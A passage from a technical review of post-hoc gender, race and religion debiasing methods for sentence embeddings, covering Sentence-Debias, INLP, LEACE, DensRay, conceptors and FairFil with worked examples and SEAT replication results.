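The mean of the male sentences is (1, 0) and that of the female sentences is (−1, 0). Subtracting each class's mean from its sentences leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5) in both classes. All the remaining variation is in topic, so PCA returns the topic axis, (0, 1). Projecting that axis out of the original vectors would leave only gender in the supposedly debiased vectors, with both male sentences at (1, 0) and both female sentences at (−1, 0).

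Using pair means gives the opposite result. The midpoint of the sport pair is (0, 5) and that of the cooking pair is (0, −5). Subtracting each midpoint from its own pair leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so PCA returns the gender axis. Projecting out that axis removes gender and keeps the topics.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Write the male version of sentence $i$ as $p_i+h_i$ and the female version as $p_i-h_i$. The midpoint $p_i$ represents what the two versions share, and $h_i$ is half the difference between them. The average of these half-differences, $\bar h$, is the gender difference common to all the sentences. PCA looks for the largest directions in a covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, and that matrix depends on the centring:

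| Mean subtracted | Covariance matrix |
|---|---|
| Each pair's | $\bar h\bar h^{\top}+\operatorname{Cov}(h)$ |
| Each class's (Equation 3) | $\operatorname{Cov}(p)+\operatorname{Cov}(h)$ |
| That of all sentences together | $\operatorname{Cov}(p)+\bar h\bar h^{\top}+\operatorname{Cov}(h)$ |

The term $\bar h\bar h^{\top}$ is the common gender difference, $\operatorname{Cov}(p)$ is the variation in everything else the sentences are about, and $\operatorname{Cov}(h)$ is how much the gender difference varies between sentences. Subtracting class means removes $\bar h\bar h^{\top}$ but keeps $\operatorname{Cov}(p)$. Subtracting one overall mean, as standard PCA software does by default, keeps both, and $\operatorname{Cov}(p)$ will probably dominate when the sentences cover varied subjects.

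There are good reasons to suspect a misprint. Manzini and colleagues, whose formula looks almost the same, subtract the mean of each defining set, which for a pair is its midpoint. The two papers also share an author, Yao Chong Lim. In Liang and colleagues' summary of the algorithm, the mean is written $\mu_i$ instead of $\mu_j$. The summary doesn't define $\mu_i$, but elsewhere it uses $i$ to number the pairs or triplets, which would fit a pair mean.

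Hard-Debias has had a similar problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe applying PCA to the ten difference vectors in one passage, but their formal definition centres each set on its own mean. Software that first subtracted the average of the ten differences would again delete the gender difference they share. A comment in Responsibly's source code calls the passage a mistake and points to the original program. Responsibly itself subtracts each pair's midpoint.

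The documentation of the released code doesn't settle the question of centring for Sentence-Debias. The documentation for *sent debias*, the public repository of Liang, Li and colleagues, gives commands for fine-tuning BERT and measuring its bias but doesn't mention centring. Meade and colleagues' repository, bias-bench, has a script for estimating the subspace, `sentence_debias_subspace.py`, and acknowledges reusing code from Liang and colleagues, but its documentation doesn't mention centring either. The description of the method in Meade and colleagues' survey also omits centring and goes straight from swapped sentences to PCA.

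We therefore don't know which centring produced the published scores. Pair means seem most likely, given the earlier work the method builds on. We can't tell from the scores, because removing a topic direction also changes cosine similarities and could lower a SEAT score by accident. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should subtract pair means, and anyone who reuses existing code should check which centring it applies just before the call to PCA.

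### The gender results

Liang and colleagues ran the six gender tests on the smaller BERT model before and after debiasing. Without fine-tuning, the effect sizes were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6: names, career and family | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| 6b: group terms, career and family | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| 7: group terms, mathematics and arts | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| 7b: names, mathematics and arts | 0.254 | 0.194 |
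| 8: group terms, science and arts | 0.399 | −0.075 |
| 8b: names, science and arts | 0.636 | 0.540 |
| Average absolute value | 0.354 | 0.256 |

Five of the six scores move closer to zero, and the average falls by more than a quarter. The scores on tests 6 and 8 end up near zero, but those on 7, 7b and 8b stay above three-quarters of their original values, so the method does not remove all the gender information that SEAT can detect.

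Debiasing made the result on Test 6b worse. The score was already low, and it became a reversed association four times as large, with women closer to career and men closer to family. On Test 6, which uses names like "John" and "Amy" instead of words like "man" and "woman", the same projection applied to the same encoder nearly removed the career stereotype. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction carries gender in every sentence.

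The team also tested BERT after fine-tuning it on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). ELMo needed no fine-tuning. Averaging the absolute values of their published scores gives:

| Encoder | Average before | Average after | Tests closer to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
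| BERT | 0.354 | 0.256 | 5 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | 0.181 | 0.218 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI | 0.365 | 0.322 | 4 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 4 of 6 |

Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that their method reduces bias on most tests, since 18 of the 30 gender scores move closer to zero. But plain BERT accounts for much of this improvement, with 5 of its 6 scores improving, compared with 13 of 24 across the other four models. The average score rises for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA and barely changes for ELMo.

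The averages also hide some large changes in individual tests. After fine-tuning on SST-2, most of the improvement comes from Test 7b, which drops from 1.153 to −0.755. The other five tests average 0.118 before debiasing and 0.103 after. On QNLI, debiasing seems to have produced a clear stereotype linking men with science, as Test 8 goes from −0.087, almost no association, to 0.716.

Fine-tuning alone changed the scores as much as debiasing did. Training on CoLA lowered BERT's average from 0.354 to 0.181, a bigger drop than Sentence-Debias achieved on plain BERT, but training on SST-2 raised the Test 7b score from 0.254 to 1.153. Liang and colleagues note that fine-tuning doesn't reduce bias consistently and can't replace a debiasing method. Judging by their averages, Sentence-Debias may not reduce bias consistently either on encoders other than plain BERT.

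The published results give effect sizes without p-values or margins of error, so it isn't clear whether small changes, such as from 0.345 to 0.333, mean anything. Some of the reported numbers also seem inconsistent. In the paper's text, BERT's score on Test 7 is 0.542 and falls to −0.033 after fine-tuning on SST-2, but the table gives 0.253 and −0.219. Tests 7 and 7b have nearly identical scores before debiasing and identical scores after it, even though they use different words to represent men and women. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

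The team also plotted the average vectors of several words in two dimensions. Before debiasing, "science" and "technology" were closer to "man", and "literature" and "art" were closer to "woman". Afterwards, these words were more evenly placed between the two. The plot illustrates the method's aim, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances, so it adds little evidence beyond the SEAT scores.

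### The religion results and the MAC score

SEAT compares two groups at a time. For Judaism, Christianity and Islam together, Liang and colleagues use a score that Manzini and colleagues introduced for words, the mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, it averages cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. If $T$ is the set of group words or sentences and $A_1,\dots,A_N$ are sets of concepts that should be unrelated to them, then

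$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,N}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr)$$

The group words might be "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and one concept might be "violent". MAC runs from 0, where all the vectors point the same way, to 2, where group and concept vectors point in opposite directions. A score of 1 means the average cosine similarity is zero, which Manzini and colleagues treat as the absence of bias. In their experiments on word vectors trained on Reddit posts, Hard-Debias raised the religion score from 0.859 to 0.934.

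Sentence-Debias moved the score closer to 1 for all three versions of BERT that Liang and colleagues tested on religion:

| Encoder | MAC before | MAC after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.035 | 0.379 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | 1.200 | 1.000 |
| BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | 0.243 | 0.757 |

The paper is inconsistent about how to read these numbers. The caption of its results table gives 1 as the ideal score, but the text cites the increase from 0.035 to 1.200 after fine-tuning on SST-2 as an example of growing bias, which makes sense only if the ideal is 0. Fine-tuning brought that score much closer to 1, and if the ideal were 0, Sentence-Debias would have made religious bias worse in two of the three cases. The caption's ideal is the better one to use because it agrees with the definition of MAC.

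Even on that reading, MAC is a poor measure of stereotyping because it never compares one group with another. Suppose the sentences about one religion have an average cosine similarity of 0.4 to a set of hostile words, and those about another religion have −0.4. The cosine distances are 0.6 and 1.4, so MAC is 1, which indicates no bias despite the large difference between the religions. If every religion instead had a similarity of 0.9 to every concept, MAC would be 0.1, which indicates severe bias, even though the religions did not differ.

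BERT's results look like this second case. A MAC of 0.035 means an average cosine similarity of 0.965, so the group and concept sentences have almost the same direction, whatever they are about. SEAT cancels out this general closeness by subtracting one similarity from another, but MAC counts it as bias. The rise to 0.379 shows that the projection made the vectors less alike, but not that the encoder now associates Jews, Christians and Muslims more equally with anything.

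### The limits that Liang and colleagues state

Liang and colleagues say that their method does not remove all the bias they measured, and that MAC, like SEAT, cannot prove that bias is absent. They also warn that further fine-tuning may reintroduce bias from the new training data. They tested only English and treated gender as binary. They note that bias may take other forms in languages with grammatical gender.

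The limitation Liang and colleagues discuss most concerns sentences that should be gendered, such as "she gave birth to me". Hard-Debias can spare gendered words by using a list based on dictionary definitions. No comparable list exists for sentences, so the researchers debiased every sentence in their task experiments. They acknowledge that this could harm performance where many sentences are legitimately gendered, but the losses they measured were mostly small.

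## What other post-hoc methods are there, and how do they differ?

The PCA step in Sentence-Debias ignores which vectors are male and which are female. Several other post-hoc methods use that information directly, and some of them come with a proof of what information the debiased embeddings no longer contain. Others don't delete a direction at all.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If a simple classifier can still tell male vectors from female ones, the gender information is still there. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this observation into a method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then deletes the direction that the classifier relies on. For two groups, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, $w\cdot x$, and chooses a group by comparing the sum with a threshold.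 The projection

$$P=I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying each embedding by $I - ww^\top/\|w\|^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, removes the component along $w$. Every embedding then has a weighted sum of zero, so this classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. The vectors with a weighted sum of zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives nullspace projection its name.

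One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often find gender in other directions. INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the larger group. The vectors are then "linearly guarded" for gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the successive directions are at right angles, and that with two groups each round removes at most one dimension.

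The team ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors and trained 300 classifiers on BERT's [CLS] vectors, which have only 768 dimensions in the smaller model. On GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words dropped from 100% to 49.3%.

The team also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between the two words in a pair that both Hard-Debias and Sentence-Debias use. Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions.

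To apply INLP to sentences, Meade and colleagues sorted Wikipedia sentences into those with a male word, those with a female word and those with no gendered word. With three classes, one round can remove more than one dimension. The projection may also remove some information about whether a sentence is about people, because sentences without gendered words are probably less often about people and the classifier could learn to use that difference.

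### One round of INLP compared with removing a principal component

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers per sentence. Sentences about sport start at (0, 3) and sentences about cooking at (0, −3). A male word adds (1, 1), and a female word subtracts (1, 1). The table shows the four resulting vectors before and after each kind of projection.

| Sentence | Original | Top principal component removed | One round of INLP |
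|---|---|---|---|
| Male, sport | (1, 4) | (0.55, −0.06) | (0, 4) |
| Male, cooking | (1, −2) | (1.20, −0.13) | (0, −2) |
| Female, sport | (−1, 2) | (−1.20, 0.13) | (0, 2) |
| Female, cooking | (−1, −4) | (−0.55, 0.06) | (0, −4) |

The top principal component, here (0.11, 0.99), mainly represents topic, as in the earlier example about sport and cooking. After it is removed, the sign of the first coordinate still identifies the gender every time.

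In this example, INLP uses a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. That boundary depends only on the first coordinate, so $w$ is (1, 0) and the projection sets the first coordinate to zero. Gender is now harder to predict, but a classifier that labels a sentence male when the second coordinate is above 3 still gets three of the four right. INLP would need a second round, which would set the second coordinate to zero too, removing the topic information and leaving all four vectors at (0, 0).

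A real encoder has enough dimensions to survive many rounds, but INLP can waste dimensions there in the same way.

### LEACE

In the example, one well-chosen direction would have been enough. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this is always so for two groups. Their central result is that no linear predictor beats a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. (A constant guess ignores the vector and gives the same answer each time. "Beats" means a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the one used in logistic regression.)

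One half of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so if both groups have the same average vector, they get the same average output. With a convex loss, predictions that vary around an average never have a lower average loss than the average itself, so the predictor does at least as well by outputting that one number for everybody.

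The male average in the example is (1, 1) and the female average is (−1, −1), so only the direction (1, 1) has to be removed. INLP chose (1, 0) because that direction separated the four points best, and it needed another round to remove what was left. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on how INLP picks its directions, which casts doubt on Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by guessing.

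Mean Projection, a simpler method that also follows from the theorem, projects out the difference between the two group averages. *Null It Out* needed 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection guards gender about as well and changes the rest of the space less. However, INLP got better WEAT scores, so the better method can depend on whether guarding or WEAT is measured.

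LEACE stands for "least-squares concept erasure", and its advantage over Mean Projection is that it changes the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions (a step known as whitening), projects out whatever correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, $W$ is the whitening matrix and $W^{+}$ reverses it. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the vectors and the labels, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects onto the directions that these covariances span after whitening. For two groups the formula reduces to

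$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the vectors' covariance matrix. The fraction is a gender score for $x$, and LEACE moves $x$ back along $\delta$ in proportion to it.

In the example, LEACE subtracts (1, 1) from both male vectors and adds it to both female ones. The sport sentences end up at (0, 3) and the cooking sentences at (0, −3), where they were before the gendered words moved them. Mean Projection also gives male and female sentences on the same topic the same vector and keeps the topics apart, but it puts sport at (−1.5, 1.5) and cooking at (1.5, −1.5). The average squared distance from the original vectors is 6.5 for Mean Projection and 2 for LEACE.

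Guarding determines which directions must be removed, but not which subspace the vectors land in. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that orthogonal projection does the least harm, because it moves each vector to the nearest point in the remaining subspace. LEACE instead uses the subspace that minimises the change, so its projection is usually oblique, meaning that vectors move at an angle other than 90 degrees to that subspace.

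This choice matters more for SEAT than for classifiers. Mean Projection and LEACE delete the same direction, so a linear formula can convert either method's embeddings into the other's. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights would therefore make the same predictions on either set. SEAT scores can still differ because they are based on cosine similarities, which the conversion can change.

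### What linear guarding does not cover

The theorem concerns linear predictors. Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways, which a nonlinear probe may detect.

Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding by accuracy and Belrose and colleagues define it by loss, and these definitions differ slightly even for linear rules. Suppose that, after erasure, three male vectors have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three female vectors have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so LEACE's condition holds. But the rule "positive means female" is still right four times out of six, although training with a convex loss would not find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. A linear score can still be informative by that measure when the groups have equal averages.

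Guarding also applies to a dataset as a whole, so gender may be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about LEACE, whose guarantee covers the whole dataset but does not extend to each class of a task.

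Guarding also doesn't force a SEAT score to zero. LEACE equalises the group averages of the sentence embeddings it was fitted on, but the group averages for SEAT's sentences, such as "This is John.", may still differ. Even fitting LEACE on SEAT's own sentences wouldn't guarantee a score of zero, because SEAT's numerator compares averages of vectors rescaled to length 1, while LEACE equalises the averages of the unscaled vectors.

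### DensRay

Sheng Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, use labels to calculate a gender direction without training a classifier. (Sheng Liang is not the Liang of Sentence-Debias.) Their method, DensRay, takes words labelled male or female and looks for the direction $q$, of length 1, that maximises

$$\alpha_{\neq}\!\!\sum_{\text{different gender}}\!\!(q\cdot d_{vw})^{2}\;-\;\alpha_{=}\!\!\sum_{\text{same gender}}\!\!(q\cdot d_{vw})^{2}$$

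where $d_{vw}$ is the difference between the vectors of words $v$ and $w$, and the two $\alpha$ values are weights. Words of different gender should be far apart along $q$, and words of the same gender close together. (The paper's prose has this the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.) The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which standard software computes directly.

The experiments used equal numbers of male and female examples and set both weights to 0.5. The variation within each gender then cancels out of the formula, leaving a quantity proportional to $(q\cdot\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages. The best $q$ is therefore the direction of $\delta$. Mean Projection uses the same direction, (1, 1) in the example above, so DensRay has the same guarantee for the vectors it was fitted on.

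DensRay differs more in where it acts, since it changes the vectors between BERT's layers. The team took 23 male and 23 female family words, collected 5,000 occurrences of them from Wikipedia for the smaller BERT and 10,000 for the larger, and calculated a separate direction for each layer. They then subtracted each token's component along that direction before passing the vectors to the next layer. BERT's weights stay the same, but its later layers receive altered input. This requires access to the encoder's layers, so it wouldn't work with a commercial service that returns only finished embeddings.

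It also weakens the guarantee. Sheng Liang and colleagues calculated all the directions in advance from the unmodified model, which they describe as a compromise for speed, although changing one layer shifts the gender direction in the next. When Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer, they fit each layer only after erasing the concept from the earlier ones, because fitting the layers independently may leave some of it in place.

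### Conceptors

The conceptor method shrinks directions instead of deleting them. A conceptor is a matrix $C$ that reproduces a set of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as well as it can while staying small. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-Cx_i\rVert^2+\alpha^{-2}\lVert C\rVert_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared entries of $C$, multiplied by a constant. The solution is

$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}$$

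Yifei and colleagues build $C$ from the vectors of gendered words in sentences and multiply every new embedding by $I-C$. If the gendered words' vectors have an average squared component of $\lambda$ along a principal direction of $R$, each new embedding keeps a fraction $1/(1+\alpha^2\lambda)$ of its component along that direction. With the default $\alpha=1$, it keeps 10% of the component when $\lambda=9$, half when $\lambda=1$, and 91% when $\lambda=0.1$.

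Conceptor debiasing shrinks no direction to zero, so it is reversible. A linear classifier can compensate with larger weights and predict gender exactly as well as before. Ravfogel and colleagues state the general rule that a reversible linear map cannot stop a linear classifier from recovering information. Conceptors may still lower a SEAT score, since they change the angles between vectors, but they don't guarantee that a probe will recover less.

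The method also pools male and female words instead of contrasting them, and shrinks the directions in which their vectors are large, which need not encode gender. In the four-vector example, it would shrink the direction that mostly encodes topic to 9% of its length and the one that mostly encodes gender to 53%. The choice of words and sentences therefore matters. Yifei and colleagues tried three word lists and three collections of text, and removed outlying words. They blame poorly chosen words for an earlier team's weak results with conceptors on BERT.

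Conceptors are attractive partly because they can be combined with logical operations. OR merges two conceptors, which with $\alpha=1$ is the same as adding their $R$ matrices. Yifei and colleagues use OR to combine word lists. OR also seems the natural choice for treating gender and race together, because it shrinks directions that matter for either, whereas AND concentrates on those that matter for both. They recommend AND for this purpose in their abstract but OR in their description of the method.

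Conceptor debiasing can damage a model's word predictions even though its shrinkage is soft. Sheng Liang and colleagues compared DensRay with an earlier version of conceptor debiasing on BERT's predictions for the first word of "___ is a professor". Unmodified BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.84 and "she" 0.13. DensRay changed these to 0.53 and 0.37. Conceptors brought them closer together, at 0.28 and 0.23, but their total fell from 0.97 to 0.51, so BERT had become worse at predicting that a pronoun belongs there.

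### FairFil

All the methods so far alter vectors with a linear formula. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) argued in *FairFil* that Sentence-Debias makes a strong assumption by treating bias as linear. They keep the encoder frozen and train a small neural network, the filter, to convert the encoder's embeddings into debiased ones. The filter has a single layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

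The training data are gender-swapped sentence pairs like those of Sentence-Debias. Let $d$ and $d'$ be the filter's outputs for the two versions, and $w$ BERT's vector for the gendered word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathcal I_{\text{NCE}}(d;d')+\beta\,\mathcal I_{\text{CLUB}}(d;w)$$

Both terms estimate mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first rewards the filter when a second network can pick out a sentence's partner from a batch of 128, which pushes the filter to make the two versions share as much meaning as possible. The second penalises the filter when the gendered word's vector can be predicted from the output, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

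The first term alone doesn't force the filter to discard gender. The partner of a male sentence is always female, so the network that matches partners could use gender to rule out wrong candidates. Still, the first term accounted for most of the drop in BERT's average SEAT score, which fell from 0.354 to 0.179 with that term alone and to 0.150 with both.

No theorem establishes what the trained filter removes. Both terms are estimates, and the second is a reliable upper bound only if another network predicts the gendered words well. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a sentence's bias comes only from its gendered words. A sentence such as "The nurse was kind" contains no gendered words to swap, so the filter can remove any stereotype in its vector only by generalising from other sentences.

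### The methods side by side

| Method | Supervision | Dimensions removed | Linear? | Guarantee | Encoder changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-Debias | Word pairs, swapped in sentences | Usually 1 | Yes | Nothing left along the estimated direction | No |
| INLP | A group label for each vector | Up to 1 per round for two groups | Yes | Linear guarding, if the rounds continue until no classifier beats guessing | No |
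| LEACE | A group label for each vector | At most the number of groups minus 1 | Yes | No linear predictor beats a constant guess on the fitted data, with the least change | No |
| Conceptors | A list of group words in sentences, without labels | None (all shrink) | Yes | None | No |
| DensRay | Group words with labels, in sentences | 1 per layer | Yes, within a layer | Equal group averages in the fitted vectors, if groups and weights are balanced | Weights no, internal vectors yes |
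| FairFil | Word pairs, swapped in sentences | Not fixed | No | None | No |

LEACE has the strongest guarantee in the table. Sentence-Debias with pair means gives the same result as Mean Projection when swapping a word shifts every sentence embedding by the same amount, as in the example, but the results can differ when the shift varies.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods keep LEACE's guarantee but are designed to preserve more useful information. Gender is correlated with profession, so erasing it can make professions harder to predict. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces an oblique projection that prevents linear classifiers from predicting gender while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels. When this projection deletes the same direction as LEACE, a classifier retrained without a weight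 penalty performs no better than it would with LEACE, for the reason given above. The projection can help when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with a weight penalty.

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) try to erase the stereotype in "salesperson" while keeping the factual gender in "king". They prove that LEACE does this when the two signals occupy perpendicular directions and are independent given the vector. Real models are unlikely to meet those conditions, so the practical version uses a threshold to decide which directions to delete and has no such guarantee. They build the projection that deletes these directions into the weights of Llama language models. In the smaller Llama 2, this reduced the influence of stereotypes on pronoun predictions by 45%, but it also reduced the influence of factual gender by 40%.

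Other methods aim at nonlinear guarding, meaning they try to prevent even nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute. An early example, *Shielded Representations* (2023), replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to move each vector to a point where the network can't distinguish the groups. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns an orthogonal projection that matches the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes the attribute gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost along with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains one network to compress a vector into a code independent of gender, and another to rebuild the vector from that code and a chosen gender.

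Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is impossible to block every nonlinear predictor of a concept such as gender without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, gender could be encrypted in the vectors, which would make it impractical to find and therefore to remove.

Two methods designed for vision-language models address the damage that projection does. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) removes a subspace found with INLP and adds back a neutral component. *IsoAct* (2026) replaces projection with isometric actions, which preserve distances, as rotations do. Applying the same rotation to every vector would leave all cosine similarities, and so every SEAT score, unchanged, so a method like this can affect SEAT only if it moves different vectors differently.

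### Methods that retrain the encoder or change its output

Comparisons of debiasing methods often include some that are not post-hoc in the sense used here, because they train the encoder further:

- Context-Debias, from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tunes the encoder until its vectors for words such as "doctor" are at right angles to those of gendered words, with a penalty for straying from the original model.
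- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) continues training on text in which some or all sentences have their gendered words swapped.
- Dropout debiasing continues training while randomly switching off more of the network than usual, which may disrupt unwanted associations between words. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) tested both this and CDA on BERT.

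Yifei and colleagues' method also has a version of this kind, CI-BERT, which inserts a conceptor after every layer and can then continue training the model.

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduces Self-Debias, which changes a model's word probabilities without retraining it. The method runs the model a second time with an added sentence describing the text as discriminatory, then lowers the probability of any word that the added sentence made more likely. The sentence embeddings don't change, so SEAT cannot evaluate the method, as Meade and colleagues point out.

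## Do the scores fall when other researchers run the tests?

Gender scores usually fall, race scores hardly change, and the results for religion are mixed. Most of this evidence comes from Meade and colleagues, who applied Sentence-Debias and INLP to four language models and ran all 17 gender, race and religion tests on each. Later papers add scores for other methods, but several reprint older figures for Sentence-Debias and INLP instead of repeating the experiments.

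### How the comparison worked

Meade and colleagues tested small versions of three encoders (BERT and its close relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa) and of GPT-2, which generates text. They averaged the last layer's token vectors to get a sentence vector, whereas Liang and colleagues had used BERT's [CLS] vector. Before debiasing, BERT's average gender score was 0.620 in Meade and colleagues' tests and 0.354 in the original paper, so it is safer to compare the two papers by the proportion of the score that debiasing removes.

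Meade and colleagues ran Liang and colleagues' Sentence-Debias code on 2.5% of English Wikipedia. Their gender list has 57 word pairs instead of ten. It adds pairs such as "policeman" and "policewoman" but has no first names. For religion, they kept the original six sets of three words. Liang and colleagues had not tested race, so Meade and colleagues used six new sets, including "black, caucasian, asian" and "africa, america, china".

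The team ran INLP with the same word lists and Ravfogel and colleagues' code, using 10,000 sentences for each class. They trained 80 classifiers for each of the three encoders but only ten for GPT-2, where training more proved unstable. With 80 classifiers, INLP deletes at least 80 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while Sentence-Debias usually deletes one.

### Gender bias in BERT

An asterisk marks scores that are significant at the 0.01 level in the one-sided test.

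| Test | BERT | Sentence-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: names, career and family | 0.931* | 0.350 | 0.317 |
| 6b: group terms, career and family | 0.090 | −0.298 | −0.354 |
| 7: group terms, mathematics and arts | −0.124 | −0.626 | −0.258 |
| 7b: names, mathematics and arts | 0.937* | 0.458* | 0.105 |
| 8: group terms, science and arts | 0.783* | 0.413 | 0.187 |
| 8b: names, science and arts | 0.858* | 0.462* | −0.004 |
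| Average absolute value | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 |

Both methods lower the average, and INLP lowers it much further. The number of significant scores falls from four to two with Sentence-Debias and to none with INLP. The two methods that retrain BERT on Wikipedia instead raise the average, to 0.722 for counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and 0.765 for dropout. Meade and colleagues suggest that projection does better because it is more aggressive, trying to remove all gender information.

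The count of significant scores overstates how well Sentence-Debias works because it leaves out the reversed association on Test 7 (women with mathematics, men with arts), which strengthened from −0.124 to −0.626.

The improvement from Sentence-Debias also comes entirely from the tests that use first names. On those three tests, the average absolute score falls from 0.909 to 0.423. On the three that use group terms such as "man" and "she", it rises from 0.332 to 0.446. One would expect the opposite, because the method estimates the gender direction from group terms and uses no first names.

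### The other three models

The appendix to Meade and colleagues' survey has the results for ALBERT and RoBERTa. The table gives average absolute effect sizes for all four models.

| Bias | Model | Before | Sentence-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 |
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.623 | 0.352 | 0.345 |
| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.940 | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 |
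| Race | BERT | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.639 |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.574 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.307 | 0.273 | 0.316 |
| Race | GPT-2 | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.447 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.460 |
| Religion | ALBERT | 0.431 | 0.241 | 0.357 |
| Religion | RoBERTa | 0.127 | 0.271 | 0.246 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 0.376 | 0.547 | 0.375 |

Sentence-Debias lowers 8 of the 12 averages and INLP lowers 7, but many of these changes are tiny. Among changes larger than 0.1, Sentence-Debias improves three averages and worsens three, while INLP improves three, all for gender, and worsens one.

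Debiasing for gender works about as well on ALBERT as on BERT. Five of ALBERT's six scores are significant before debiasing and three afterwards, with either method. The three that stay significant are from the tests that use first names, plausibly because the word list contains no names. RoBERTa has the strongest gender associations before debiasing and keeps most of them. All five of its significant scores stay significant with either method, and its score for names with mathematics and arts falls only from 1.460 to 1.372 with Sentence-Debias and 1.407 with INLP.

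In unmodified GPT-2, none of the six gender scores was significant, so there was little measured bias to remove. Meade and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt SEAT, not as evidence that GPT-2 is unbiased. Sentence-Debias more than doubled their average. It raised the score on test 8 from −0.224 to 0.306 but lowered the score on test 8b from −0.287 to −0.667, although both tests measure the same stereotype about science and arts, 8 with group terms and 8b with names. INLP barely changed GPT-2's averages for any of the three biases, perhaps because ten classifiers remove too little.

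### Race

Sentence-Debias had almost no effect on racial bias in BERT. None of the seven scores moved by more than 0.03, and the six that were significant before debiasing were still significant afterwards. On SEAT-4, for example, the score was 0.901 before and 0.902 after.

The word lists may be part of the problem. Replacing "africa" with "america" or "china" in a Wikipedia sentence changes the place it is about, so the main direction of difference may represent geography more than race. The lists also contain no first names, which most of the race tests use. But the missing names can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell by less than 0.03 on the two tests that use group terms, 3b and 5b.

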